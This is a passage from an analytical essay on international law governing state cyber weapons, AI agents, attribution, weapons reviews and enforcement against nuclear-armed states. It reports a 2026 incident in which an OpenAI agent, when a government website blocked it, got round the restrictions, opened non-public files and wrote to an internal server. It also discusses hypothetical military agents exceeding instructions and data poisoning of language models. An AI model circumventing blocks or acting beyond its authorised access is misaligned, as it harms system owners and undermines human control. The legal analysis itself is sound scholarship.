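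The mildest breach is a violation of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. The Tallinn experts agreed that an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage in another country or interferes with that country's essential government functions, such as elections or tax collection. They could not agree on whether an intrusion that breaks nothing violates sovereignty.

Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle, and that a cyber operation falling short of intervention breaks no additional rule derived from it. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that merely penetrating French systems without permission could breach French sovereignty. Britain's view suits a country whose agencies routinely enter foreign networks, but self-interest doesn't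 fully explain the disagreement, because France also conducts offensive operations.

The Nicaragua case gives France some support. The International Court of Justice found that American reconnaissance planes had violated Nicaraguan airspace, although the American representative had described the flights as unarmed and high-altitude. The planes violated it by entering, even without causing damage. Britain can answer that states have long had detailed rules for airspace but have never agreed on equivalent rules for networks.

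Intervention is more serious. A state intervenes unlawfully if it coerces another state over a matter that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had done this by training, arming and financing the contras. Lawyers disagree about whether coercion requires an attempt to force a particular decision, or whether it is enough to take away a government's control over something it is entitled to run. Britain leans towards the second, wider reading. In 2022 another attorney general, Suella Braverman, listed disruption of energy supplies, medical care, economic stability and elections as possible examples. In practice this brings the British and French positions closer than the argument about sovereignty suggests, at least for operations that do serious harm.

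The UN Charter's ban on the use of force applies whatever the weapon, as the International Court of Justice said in 1996. The usual test for a cyber operation is whether its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) gives the examples of shutting down an electricity grid in winter and opening a dam above an inhabited area. The Tallinn experts unanimously agreed that Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges, was a use of force. Operations that only cause economic loss are harder to classify. France has said that an operation with no physical effects could still be a use of force, while other governments are more cautious.

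In *The Illusion of Sovereignty*, Andreichyn and Demediuk (2026) draw on their experience of Russia's invasion of Ukraine to criticise the comparison with physical strikes. They argue that an aggressor can keep each destructive operation just below the threshold even though the operations together threaten the victim's survival, and that the victim's allies then treat the law as a reason to hold back. This is a serious criticism, but lowering the threshold would have a drawback because the threshold is linked to the right of self-defence.

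Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence only after an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. On that view, if more cyber operations counted as force, more victim states could lawfully respond with missiles. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the victim would have to report it to the Security Council.

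Even well-known incidents are hard to classify. The National classifies both Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply as armed attacks, but the Tallinn experts were divided over Stuxnet. The case for including the Ukrainian attack seems even weaker, since the blackout affected around 225,000 customers and lasted only a few hours.

### The meaning of "attack" in war

Once states are in an armed conflict, international humanitarian law also applies. Under its rule of distinction, the parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A power station that supplies an army base may be a lawful target, but whether an attack on it is proportionate would depend on how many homes and hospitals share its electricity.

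These rules mainly govern "attacks", which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". It is not obvious when deleting or freezing something on a computer is violence. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja sets out the competing answers:

- An operation is an attack only if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or damage physical objects.
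- It is also an attack if the target stops working so badly that somebody has to replace physical parts.
- It is an attack if it disables the target, even when nothing is physically damaged.
- It may be an attack if it only corrupts or destroys data.

All the Tallinn experts could accept the narrowest of these answers, and most counted the need to replace parts as damage. Ukraine recently adopted both positions. Several states have begun to treat data as an object that the law protects. A possible fifth answer is that a cyber operation alone can never be an attack. Liivoja says nobody seems to endorse this publicly, but he suspects it may have some silent supporters.

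Suppose malware wipes every computer in an enemy city's pension office, and technicians take a month to restore them. On the narrow readings, this is not an attack, so the rule protecting civilian objects from attack does not apply, even if thousands of people go without money for food. On the broader readings, it is an unlawful attack. Hospitals are better protected because parties to a conflict must respect medical services whether or not an operation counts as an attack.

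### Three hard cases

NotPetya probably broke international law, but it is hard to say which rule. In February 2018 the British government accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty, three months before Wright denied that sovereignty was a separate rule. On the French view, the worm violated sovereignty in every country where it disabled computers. The argument that it was a prohibited intervention is reasonable for Ukraine but weak elsewhere, because Russia does not seem to have been trying to make Denmark or the United States do anything. There is no public evidence that NotPetya killed anyone or wrecked equipment, so it was a use of force only if economic damage can be enough.

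Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, so humanitarian law may offer a better argument. Most of the affected machines needed new software rather than new parts, so NotPetya counts as an attack under the two broader readings of the term. If it was an attack, it was almost certainly unlawful. The Lieber Institute's article on legal reviews gives the example of an indiscriminate tool that targets everyone who visits a website, whether or not they are combatants. NotPetya targeted users of a Ukrainian accounting program in much the same way, then spread well beyond them.

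International law restricts a state much less when it plants access in a power grid and leaves it unused. The access has caused no damage, so it is neither a use of force nor an armed attack. While it is secret, it probably isn't intervention either, because something nobody knows about can't coerce them. If the state reveals the access, or hints at it during a crisis, the ban on threats may apply.

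That leaves sovereignty, on which states disagree. The African Union holds that unauthorised access to another state's infrastructure is unlawful even if it does no harm. Under the British position, such access may break no rule. The victim also has to distinguish the access from espionage, which most lawyers think international law does not prohibit as such. On some governments' reading, Volt Typhoon's presence in American networks could therefore be legal for the same reason that American spying in Chinese networks could be.

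The third case is an AI agent that strikes a target nobody selected. For example, a state at war might send an agent to disable an enemy air-defence network, and the agent might shut down a hospital's computers on the way. The law still applies to the operation even though the agent chose the target. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If no person will see the target before the agent acts, the commander must meet that duty beforehand, by having good grounds to expect that the agent will attack only lawful targets.

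A commander who launches an agent whose effects he cannot limit has made an indiscriminate attack, even if it happens to hit only soldiers' computers. But if he tested the agent properly and it then did something no reasonable person would have predicted, the damage to the hospital may be an accident that broke no rule. He could not use this defence if he had avoided finding out how the agent behaved, though a court would struggle to tell an unpredictable failure from one that proper testing would have revealed.

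In peacetime, an unplanned strike on a hospital would probably not count as intervention, which seems to require an intention to coerce. Whether it counted as an armed attack would depend mainly on its effects, because most of the Tallinn experts thought the attacker's intention was irrelevant. The victim state could therefore have a right to use force in self-defence even if nobody had ordered the operation.

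### How much AI changes the law

In November 2025 the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held a two-day workshop on this question for scholars, some with operational or technical experience. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that participants expected AI to make cyber operations harder to detect, larger in scale and available to more states and groups. Some argued that this was a difference of degree, since AI does not widen the range of effects a cyber operation can have, and that existing law was generally sufficient. Others were reluctant to draw that conclusion while the technology was changing so quickly, and worried that the number of operations could outgrow states' ability to defend themselves.

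The argument from effects is strong for the rules on force, which depend on what happened to the victim. A blackout counts the same under those rules whoever or whatever caused it. AI matters more under the rules on war, which also depend on what the attacker could foresee. Workshop participants pointed to malware that uses a generative model to rewrite its own code without human help. They also discussed operations that feed false data to an enemy's AI system, whose reaction the attacker may not be able to predict.

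The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, and fewer are feasible when an operation takes seconds. It may therefore sometimes be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without checking it. But people also stop checking out of habit, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether they skipped a check for that reason or because they lacked time. Participants noted that the available tests often cannot give commanders much more certainty.

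AI also makes the dispute about data more important. If data is not an object, the central targeting rules may not protect a civilian dataset, even when other systems depend on it. A small amount of malicious data can corrupt a language model, and the damage can spread if people use that model to write code for other systems. Some experts would protect only essential data. The workshop report calls this unworkable, partly because it is hard to say when data stops being essential.

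Civilians may lawfully be targeted while they take a direct part in hostilities, and participants also discussed when this applies to a civilian engineer who works on an AI weapon. Most thought that an engineer stops taking part once he no longer controls or oversees the tool, like a civilian who has laid a bomb and left, unless he is likely to take part again. They disagreed about engineers who travel with troops. Some thought these engineers lose their protection only while they are changing the system, and others thought they lose it for as long as they are available to change it. The second view could expose a contractor to attack for the whole length of a contract.

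The same concerns came up at CyCon 2026, the annual conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn, where Liivoja reports that AI in armed conflict has become a major subject. Speakers discussed how much human judgment is possible when systems are fast and opaque. They also called for legal checks throughout a system's life, with a role for the companies that make it. Several panels acknowledged that broad reform of humanitarian treaties is unrealistic for now. The law will have to develop through military guidance, national legislation and states' published positions, which gives the 37 governments that have published one a large influence over it.

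A narrower project by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looks more promising. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would identify the computer systems of protected medical units, as a red cross identifies an ambulance. Attackers could check for it without revealing themselves. The emblem could be more useful for AI agents than for people, since a state could instruct an agent to look for it and stop if it finds one. It would cover only medical services already entitled to the physical emblem, and it can't protect anyone from an attacker who wants to hit hospitals.

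### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom and North Korea) are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and India and Israel did not sign. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes a similar duty on all states. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and its law requires regular reports to Congress on the results of its cyber weapon reviews. The Protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the five nuclear-armed parties conduct them properly.

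A reviewer begins by asking whether the weapon can be aimed at a military target and whether its effects can be limited to that target. The weapon's design may raise other questions. For example, a tool that does harm when somebody performs an apparently harmless act may count as a booby trap, which is subject to special rules. According to the Lieber Institute's article on reviews, a state making its own weapon should begin the review at the concept stage and continue it through design and testing. A state buying a weapon should review it while considering the offer, even if the seller's government has already done so.

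This procedure suits a missile, which stays much the same after approval, better than a cyber tool, which often needs changes for each target. The Tallinn Manual calls for a new review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects unaltered. Germany combines reviews with the planning of particular operations, so the lawyer sees the tool in roughly the form soldiers will use.

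A system that keeps learning makes both solutions difficult. It may behave differently next month even if nobody has deliberately modified it, so there is no obvious point at which to repeat the legal review. An agent that writes new code during an operation could make a significant change after the last human approval. A state could prevent the system from learning once deployed, or limit which tools and networks it can reach, and then review those limits instead of every possible action. The review would still depend on tests in simulated networks, which reproduce real ones imperfectly.

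According to the article, software that was not originally military should be reviewed when a state acquires it for use in conflict. But a defence ministry may buy a commercial model to repair its own software and start using it for attack much later. The ministry may also know little about how the company trained the model, and the company may keep releasing new versions.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition that would cover such a model earlier. An AI system would count as weaponised if somebody deliberately uses it to cause harm or if it is immediately capable of causing harm. The ability to generate zero-day exploits would be enough, regardless of what the developer intended. This seems too broad for Article 36, because it would require a weapons review of the same model that a hospital uses to find flaws in its own systems. But relying on intended use has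 a real weakness too, because a ministry can postpone the review by postponing the decision to attack.

The largest gap may be that reviews do not include cyber tools that states intend to use below the threshold of armed conflict. An intelligence service can therefore build a tool for peacetime sabotage without having it reviewed, and much of what states do to each other's networks happens in peacetime.

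### Whether limits on use reach back into design

The best objection to premise 2 is that the law already limits what states may build, since a weapon that nobody can aim is unlawful however carefully its owner behaves. The ICRC takes this position in *Humanitarian action in the digital age*, which argues that warring parties must not use technology that cannot reliably distinguish civilian from military objects, and that nobody should develop it. The 1996 opinion supports the rule against using such weapons and holds that humanitarian law applies to future weapons.

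International law restricts the development of weapons less clearly than their use. The judges wrote that states must never use weapons incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets, but did not say that states must never make them. Article 36 partly fills this gap by requiring a state to assess, during development, whether using the weapon would be unlawful. If the state finds that every use would be, it has no lawful military reason to continue. This restricts development, but only parties to the Protocol are clearly bound by it, and they judge their own weapons.

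It also rules out few weapons. The judges thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, but would not conclude that it must always be unlawful. They split seven to seven on a finding that it would generally be unlawful but might not be when a state's survival is at stake, and the finding passed on the president's casting vote. If nuclear weapons can fall outside the category of weapons that are always unlawful, most malware can too. Stuxnet spread to many computers that had nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme, but its payload was designed to act only on particular industrial equipment. A worm that destroys whatever it reaches would be very hard to defend in a review.

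Whether an AI agent is indiscriminate depends on its goal and limits. One that can attack only a fixed list of military networks resembles Stuxnet in this respect, while one with a broad goal and no working limits is closer to the worm. Both agents may use the same model, so the law can in principle forbid the second agent without forbidding the model. The objection that a weapon is indiscriminate does very little to restrict planted access. A state can target a single substation precisely, and it usually plants access in peacetime, when neither the law on indiscriminate weapons nor the duty to review weapons clearly applies.

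## State responsibility and enforcement against a nuclear-armed state

A state that uses a cyber weapon unlawfully owes its victim a remedy. According to Premise 3, a nuclear-armed state can ignore this obligation because nobody can enforce international law against it. Before seeking enforcement, the victim has to show that the state was responsible. AI makes responsibility harder to investigate but changes little in the legal analysis. Enforcement was weak long before AI, often for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

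### Who did it, and whose act it was

Investigators make a technical attribution by comparing an operation's code, rented servers, working hours and targets with those of earlier operations. An intelligence agency may also already be watching from inside the suspect's network. Attackers plant false clues to mislead investigators. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a forged trace of North Korean code. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky spotted the forgery within weeks, and American prosecutors later charged GRU officers over the attack.

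AI may remove some of the clues that identify an attacker. If Chinese, North Korean and criminal hackers all run the same free framework, the framework is poor evidence of who is using it, and an agent that writes new code for each target leaves investigators fewer habits to compare. Anthropic could trace the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its model. If a state runs a model on its own computers, no company can trace the attack this way.

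The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules on legal attribution in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, completed in 2001 and usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state, regardless of the organ's rank or function. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, is such an organ, so if investigators can show that its officers released a worm, they have nearly established legal attribution to Russia.

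A state's responsibility for its proxies is harder to establish. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the particular operations in which the contras broke the law. Nayak and colleagues recount that a state could finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan an operation as a whole without meeting this test. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission kept the stricter one.

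On that test, a government could give a criminal gang an AI agent and a list of suitable targets and still avoid responsibility for the gang's attacks. It might still have broken the law by supplying the agent, since the Court found that arming and training the contras was unlawful. The government might also be responsible for the attacks themselves if it hosted the agent on its own servers and could stop it at any moment. That is arguably closer to effective control than anything the United States had over the contras, but no court has decided such a case.

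There is also no settled standard of proof for a public accusation, and governments rarely publish their best evidence because it would reveal how they got it. Nayak and colleagues assume attribution in their proposal, but say a working system would have to exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. This would be fairer, but it could exclude the most reliable evidence. They suggest sealed submissions, which international criminal courts already use to protect sources.

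### Why an agent's autonomy does not release the state

Suppose a military cyber command uses an AI agent to attack an enemy ministry, and the agent then disables a hospital in a neutral country. The command is a state organ, so under Article 4 the operation is an act of the state, even if no person chose the agent's later steps.

Under Article 7, a state remains responsible for an organ acting in its official capacity "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The rule was presumably written for disobedient officials, and software is not an official. But a state that must answer for a soldier who ignores orders can hardly avoid responsibility for a program that exceeds its instructions.

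The government might plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. The defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. A government that releases an agent knowing that such systems sometimes exceed their instructions has probably assumed that risk.

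Under Article 2, an act attributable to a state is unlawful only if it also breaches one of the state's obligations, and a few of the relevant rules depend on what the attacker intended or could foresee. The hospital's failure may therefore be attributable to the state even if the state did not break every rule that a deliberate attack would break.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that might weaken the law. It would make a state responsible for the harm its autonomous system causes within the limits the state authorised. The state would escape responsibility if it could show that the system had scored high enough for human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. Article 7 contains no such exception, so a state with good records whose agent exceeded its parameters could be better off under the new treaty than it is now.

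### A private agent in an Australian government portal

The law helps much less when no state deployed the system. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the infrastructure behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the website blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

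The damage seems to have been small. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the non-public material consisted of data such as aggregate statistics and internal file names. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Australian ministers were angrier about the delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox.

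None of the rules on attribution makes this an act of the United States. OpenAI is not a state organ, and nothing public suggests that the American government ordered or controlled the test. Under Article 11, the breach would become an American act if the government adopted it as its own, but it has no reason to. Australia can investigate OpenAI under Australian criminal law, and has set up a taskforce that will consider whether to investigate.

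The remaining way to hold the home state responsible is through a duty of due diligence. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. France and Germany say that this duty applies to cyber operations. Britain has said that state practice does not yet establish a specific rule for cyberspace, and the United States has not accepted one either.

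Even the French and German position would probably not help Australia here. The duty to stop an activity applies only once a government knows about it, and OpenAI itself did not discover the breach for almost eight weeks. Many lawyers also limit the duty to serious harm. The argument would be stronger if a government did nothing after learning that a company's agents had repeatedly entered foreign systems. A state that wanted deniability might use this gap, since a private company's "test" could hit a foreign target without instructions from any official.

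### Can human control be scored?

Nayak and colleagues hope that their scores for human control will make state responsibility easier to apply. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and combines five weighted dimensions: understanding the system (25 percent), predicting its actions (25 percent), the ability to stop it (30 percent), the time available to intervene (10 percent) and the ability to audit it afterwards (10 percent). Of the eleven operations scored, Volt Typhoon had the highest score, 0.66, and a failed Russian attack on Ukraine's grid in 2022 had the lowest, 0.19.

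The pass mark for each target is 0.7 times the probability that the target is civilian, plus 0.3 times (1 − 1/R), where R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The paper sets R at 15, so the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875 for a target that is 85 percent likely to be civilian, and 0.98 for one that is certainly civilian. The paper acknowledges that no court has adopted a ratio of 15.

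The paper also describes its weights as illustrative, and its authors assigned the scores themselves. As a check, they had three instances of a large language model score the same cases from one-line summaries. The three instances produced similar scores. They rated every real operation lower than the authors had, with none above 0.37, and failed a well-governed hypothetical system that the authors had passed at 0.91. Their agreement is weak evidence because copies of a model are likely to share the same mistakes. The authors say the exercise is no substitute for a panel of human experts.

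Some scores do not seem to follow the paper's own rules. A system with no way to abort should score 0 for the ability to stop it, but NotPetya scores 0.29, even though the paper says it had no built-in abort.

A more basic problem is the paper's definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires a system that selects its own targets and chooses its own actions against them. The paper therefore excludes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, because human operators carried it out. By the same test, it should arguably exclude Volt Typhoon, its highest-scoring case, because Microsoft described the group's members typing commands by hand inside their victims' networks.

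Worms such as Stuxnet resemble AI agents in some ways. Nobody approved each infection, and a worm can be just as hard to recall as an agent, which is a reason to judge both by how well their makers limited them. But Stuxnet followed fixed rules, and its makers chose in advance which equipment it would damage. An AI agent can act in ways its makers never specified, so it is less predictable, though a state could also instruct it to check a target and stop. Scores for worms released between 2010 and 2017 therefore don't measure how well states control such agents.

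The paper is more useful as a record of what happened afterwards. Governments or security companies had publicly attributed all eleven operations, but almost no legal consequences or compensation followed.

### The Security Council and the International Court

If a victim state proves its case, the responsible state must, under the Articles, stop the act and, where circumstances require, promise not to repeat it. It must also make full reparation, which can include lost profits. Every country that NotPetya damaged could bring its own claim. Russia could reply that many victims had not installed Microsoft's patch, since a court considers a victim's negligence when it works out reparation. No state has taken the case to an international court, so nobody has had to argue this.

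The UN Security Council has the strongest enforcement powers. Once it finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, even if no one has broken the law. It could therefore order a state to stop building cyber weapons, which are otherwise legal to possess, much as it ordered North Korea to end its ballistic missile programme. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto such a decision, even one about its own conduct. In February 2022 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. A resolution about Russian malware would have been no more likely to pass. The UN General Assembly can condemn a permanent member by majority vote, and did so days later, but it can't impose binding sanctions.

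No state holds a veto at the International Court of Justice, but the Court can hear a case only if both states have consented. A state can give general consent in advance to most kinds of dispute, agree in a treaty that the Court may hear disputes about that treaty, or consent to a single case. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, India and Pakistan have given general consent that is still in force, and each attached exceptions. No widely accepted treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over state cyberattacks as such.

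Nicaragua was able to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice because the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction decades earlier. The United States challenged the Court's power to hear the case, lost, and refused to take part in the rest of the proceedings. In 1985 it announced that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Court ruled against the United States the following year and held that it owed Nicaragua reparation. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 under a new government, before the Court had ordered a specific payment.

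In 2022 Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention, which both had joined, arguing that Russia had used false claims of genocide to justify its invasion. The Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. In 2024 the judges decided that the treaty did not let them rule on the legality of the invasion. So even when states have consented to a court's jurisdiction through a treaty, the court may be able to rule on only a peripheral part of their dispute.

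### Sanctions and the North Korean case

Governments can impose sanctions without the Security Council's permission. In July 2020 the EU imposed its first cyber sanctions, and the targets included the GRU unit it held responsible for NotPetya. The sanctions froze any assets the unit had in the EU and banned payments to it, but the unit probably had little money there. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments went much further and immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. They did this despite Russia's nuclear weapons, but losing access to the money did not make Russia end the war.

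North Korea is the hardest test because it has faced both kinds of sanctions for so long. The Security Council first imposed broad sanctions in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and by 2017 had banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. The resolutions targeted nuclear weapons and missiles rather than hacking. North Korea still carried out five more nuclear tests and built one of the world's most active hacking programmes.

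Sanctions may have encouraged the hacking, since a country that cannot sell coal legally has a strong reason to steal cryptocurrency. In early 2024 the UN's panel of experts on the sanctions said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks that took about $3 billion from cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. That March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and it closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force, but the Security Council had lost its independent investigators. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate, and North Korea's defenders can dismiss it as partisan. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea.

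This is fairly strong evidence that trade sanctions cannot stop a determined state from building cyber weapons, because hackers need far fewer imports than a missile factory. It is weaker evidence about China, which has a great deal of trade to lose, whereas North Korea had little trade with the countries that wanted to punish it. But those countries would also lose heavily if they sanctioned China, which makes a threat of sanctions less believable.

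### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a wronged state may take, without using force, to make the wrongdoer comply with international law. The victim might suspend a trade or aviation treaty, or disable the servers from which an attack is coming. Countermeasures are the most realistic legal response for a state with substantial cyber capabilities of its own because they don't require approval from the UN Security Council or a court.

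The Articles on State Responsibility limit countermeasures. A victim state may target only the responsible state, and must keep its response in proportion to the injury and as reversible as possible. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats. It should first call on the responsible state to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Britain has said that a victim does not always have to give warning of a cyber countermeasure, because a warning could make it ineffective.

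A victim state's response must aim to bring the responsible state into compliance, not to punish it. Once an attack is over, the victim can still press for compensation, but it may not simply damage something of equal value. If it has blamed the wrong country, its response is itself unlawful, which is a reason for care when an AI agent may have planted the evidence. A victim that responds with its own AI agent must also keep the agent out of third countries' networks.

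Small states may lack the means to do any of this. In 2019 Estonia argued that uninjured states may take countermeasures in support of an injured one, and France rejected the idea the same year. Article 54 leaves the question open. A strong ally's help would matter a good deal to a country like Estonia, though the ally might hesitate to confront Russia over damage it hadn't suffered itself.

States may also take countermeasures only against a state that has committed a wrongful act, and building a cyber weapon without using it is generally not one.

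### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Deterrence is meant to prevent a wrongful act by making a state expect to lose more than it gains. It may already limit the worst attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that nobody has taken down the American grid. This is some evidence that deterrence works, though a rival may have had no reason to cause a blackout outside a war. If the American agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, deterrence has not stopped China from gaining access to American systems for use in a war.

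A bolder proposal would deter states from developing the most powerful AI systems at all. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of it, or lose control of it. Each would sabotage the other's project, first by covertly degrading the training of its models and, if necessary, by physically destroying data centres. Knowing this, neither would make a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

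Hendrycks and Khoja add that the states should agree on an escalation ladder, discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and allow some checking of each other's projects. Their clearest red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement.

Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that anyone would believe the threat. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that the supply chain for AI chips is fragile, and that security at most AI companies is poor. This answers part of the objection, because a state might delay a project for months without hitting every target,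 but it would still have to avoid starting a war.

States would also struggle to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could miss a real breakthrough or attack an ordinary cloud-computing project. Mazarr fears a hair-trigger balance as a result. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM rewards the side that attacks early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it.

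A state might also continue its project regardless. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and co-authors that a state loses its project whether it stops the work itself or another state sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one that continues must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down and makes its intentions clearer.

Some critics would rather make the attack seem unnecessary. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to damage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could commit not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They admit that such a promise is hard to believe if the technology might remove every penalty for breaking it, or if a later president might want different things. They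 think the promise would be easier to believe if rivals were unsure that AI could give anyone such an advantage.

MAIM has two further problems as a way to control cyber weapons. The sabotage would depend on cyber weapons, so every participant would need a large supply of them and planted access to its rivals' data centres. Sabotage would also be hard to justify legally. A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation, and physically destroying a data centre would almost certainly be a use of force. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power, but training a model is neither an armed attack, which the UN Charter requires for self-defence, nor an imminent one, which some governments consider sufficient.

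### What nuclear weapons add

Much of this weakness would remain if nuclear weapons did not exist. The permanent members of the Security Council received their vetoes in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb. The International Court of Justice needs a state's consent to hear a case against it, whether that state is Iran or Russia. State immunity protects Bahrain in British courts, except where judges have found exceptions. China's best protection against sanctions is the size of its economy.

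Iran is a useful comparison because it has no nuclear weapons and few powerful allies. American officials blamed it for the Shamoon malware, which wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi state oil company in 2012, and Iran paid no compensation. In 2022 Albania accused Iran of crippling the Albanian government's online services and broke off diplomatic relations, and the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days, Albania reported another attack by the same hackers.

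Nuclear weapons clearly weaken one means of enforcement, the threat of large-scale force. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes the doctrine that two countries whose arsenals can survive a first strike are each deterred by near-certain retaliation. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but no country has done that to North Korea since it built a bomb. Bombing a Russian or Chinese cyber command would carry a small chance of nuclear war, which no likely benefit would justify.

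AI might eventually weaken the protection that nuclear weapons give a state if it helped another state find or disable its nuclear forces. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that such an effort is unlikely to succeed completely. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed even a few dozen warheads would leave enough for devastating retaliation.

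Premise 3 is therefore right that nobody can compel a nuclear-armed state to obey, but nuclear weapons matter less than it implies. Other governments can still freeze such a state's money, expel its diplomats and disrupt its hackers' servers, and they have done all three to Russia. But they can't be sure that these measures will change the state's behaviour.

Force would also be a poor way to remove cyber weapons from a state without nuclear arms. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. An air strike can kill hackers and wreck their computers, but it can't destroy a copy of an exploit or an AI model stored elsewhere. Centrifuges are a much better target because they take years to replace.

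## Voluntary norms at the United Nations and between states

Even if nobody can force a nuclear-armed state to obey the law, other governments can still try to agree with it on how states should behave. In cyberspace nearly all such agreements have been voluntary, and according to premise 4 they do not restrain the states that matter. This is close to true of the norms UN members accepted in 2015, but less clearly true of a narrower promise China made to the United States that year.

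### How a norm differs from a legal rule

A voluntary norm is an agreed standard of state behaviour that, unlike a treaty or a customary rule, creates no legal duty. This matters most after a breach, because a victim state may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, only against a state that has broken a legal rule. If only a voluntary norm was broken, the victim is limited to acts that were already lawful, such as expelling diplomats or making a public accusation.

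Governments also agree on confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make misunderstandings less likely. For example, the UN keeps a directory of officials whom other governments can call during a cyber incident. The directory helps a government ask about an attack but doesn't limit what anyone may attack.

Norms and law can overlap. One UN norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, which closely resembles the duty of due diligence that France accepts and Britain doubts. The CircleID commentary *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* treats the norm as binding law that a UN expert group confirmed in 2021. But that group listed it as a voluntary norm, so the claim is stronger than its report supports.

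### The eleven norms

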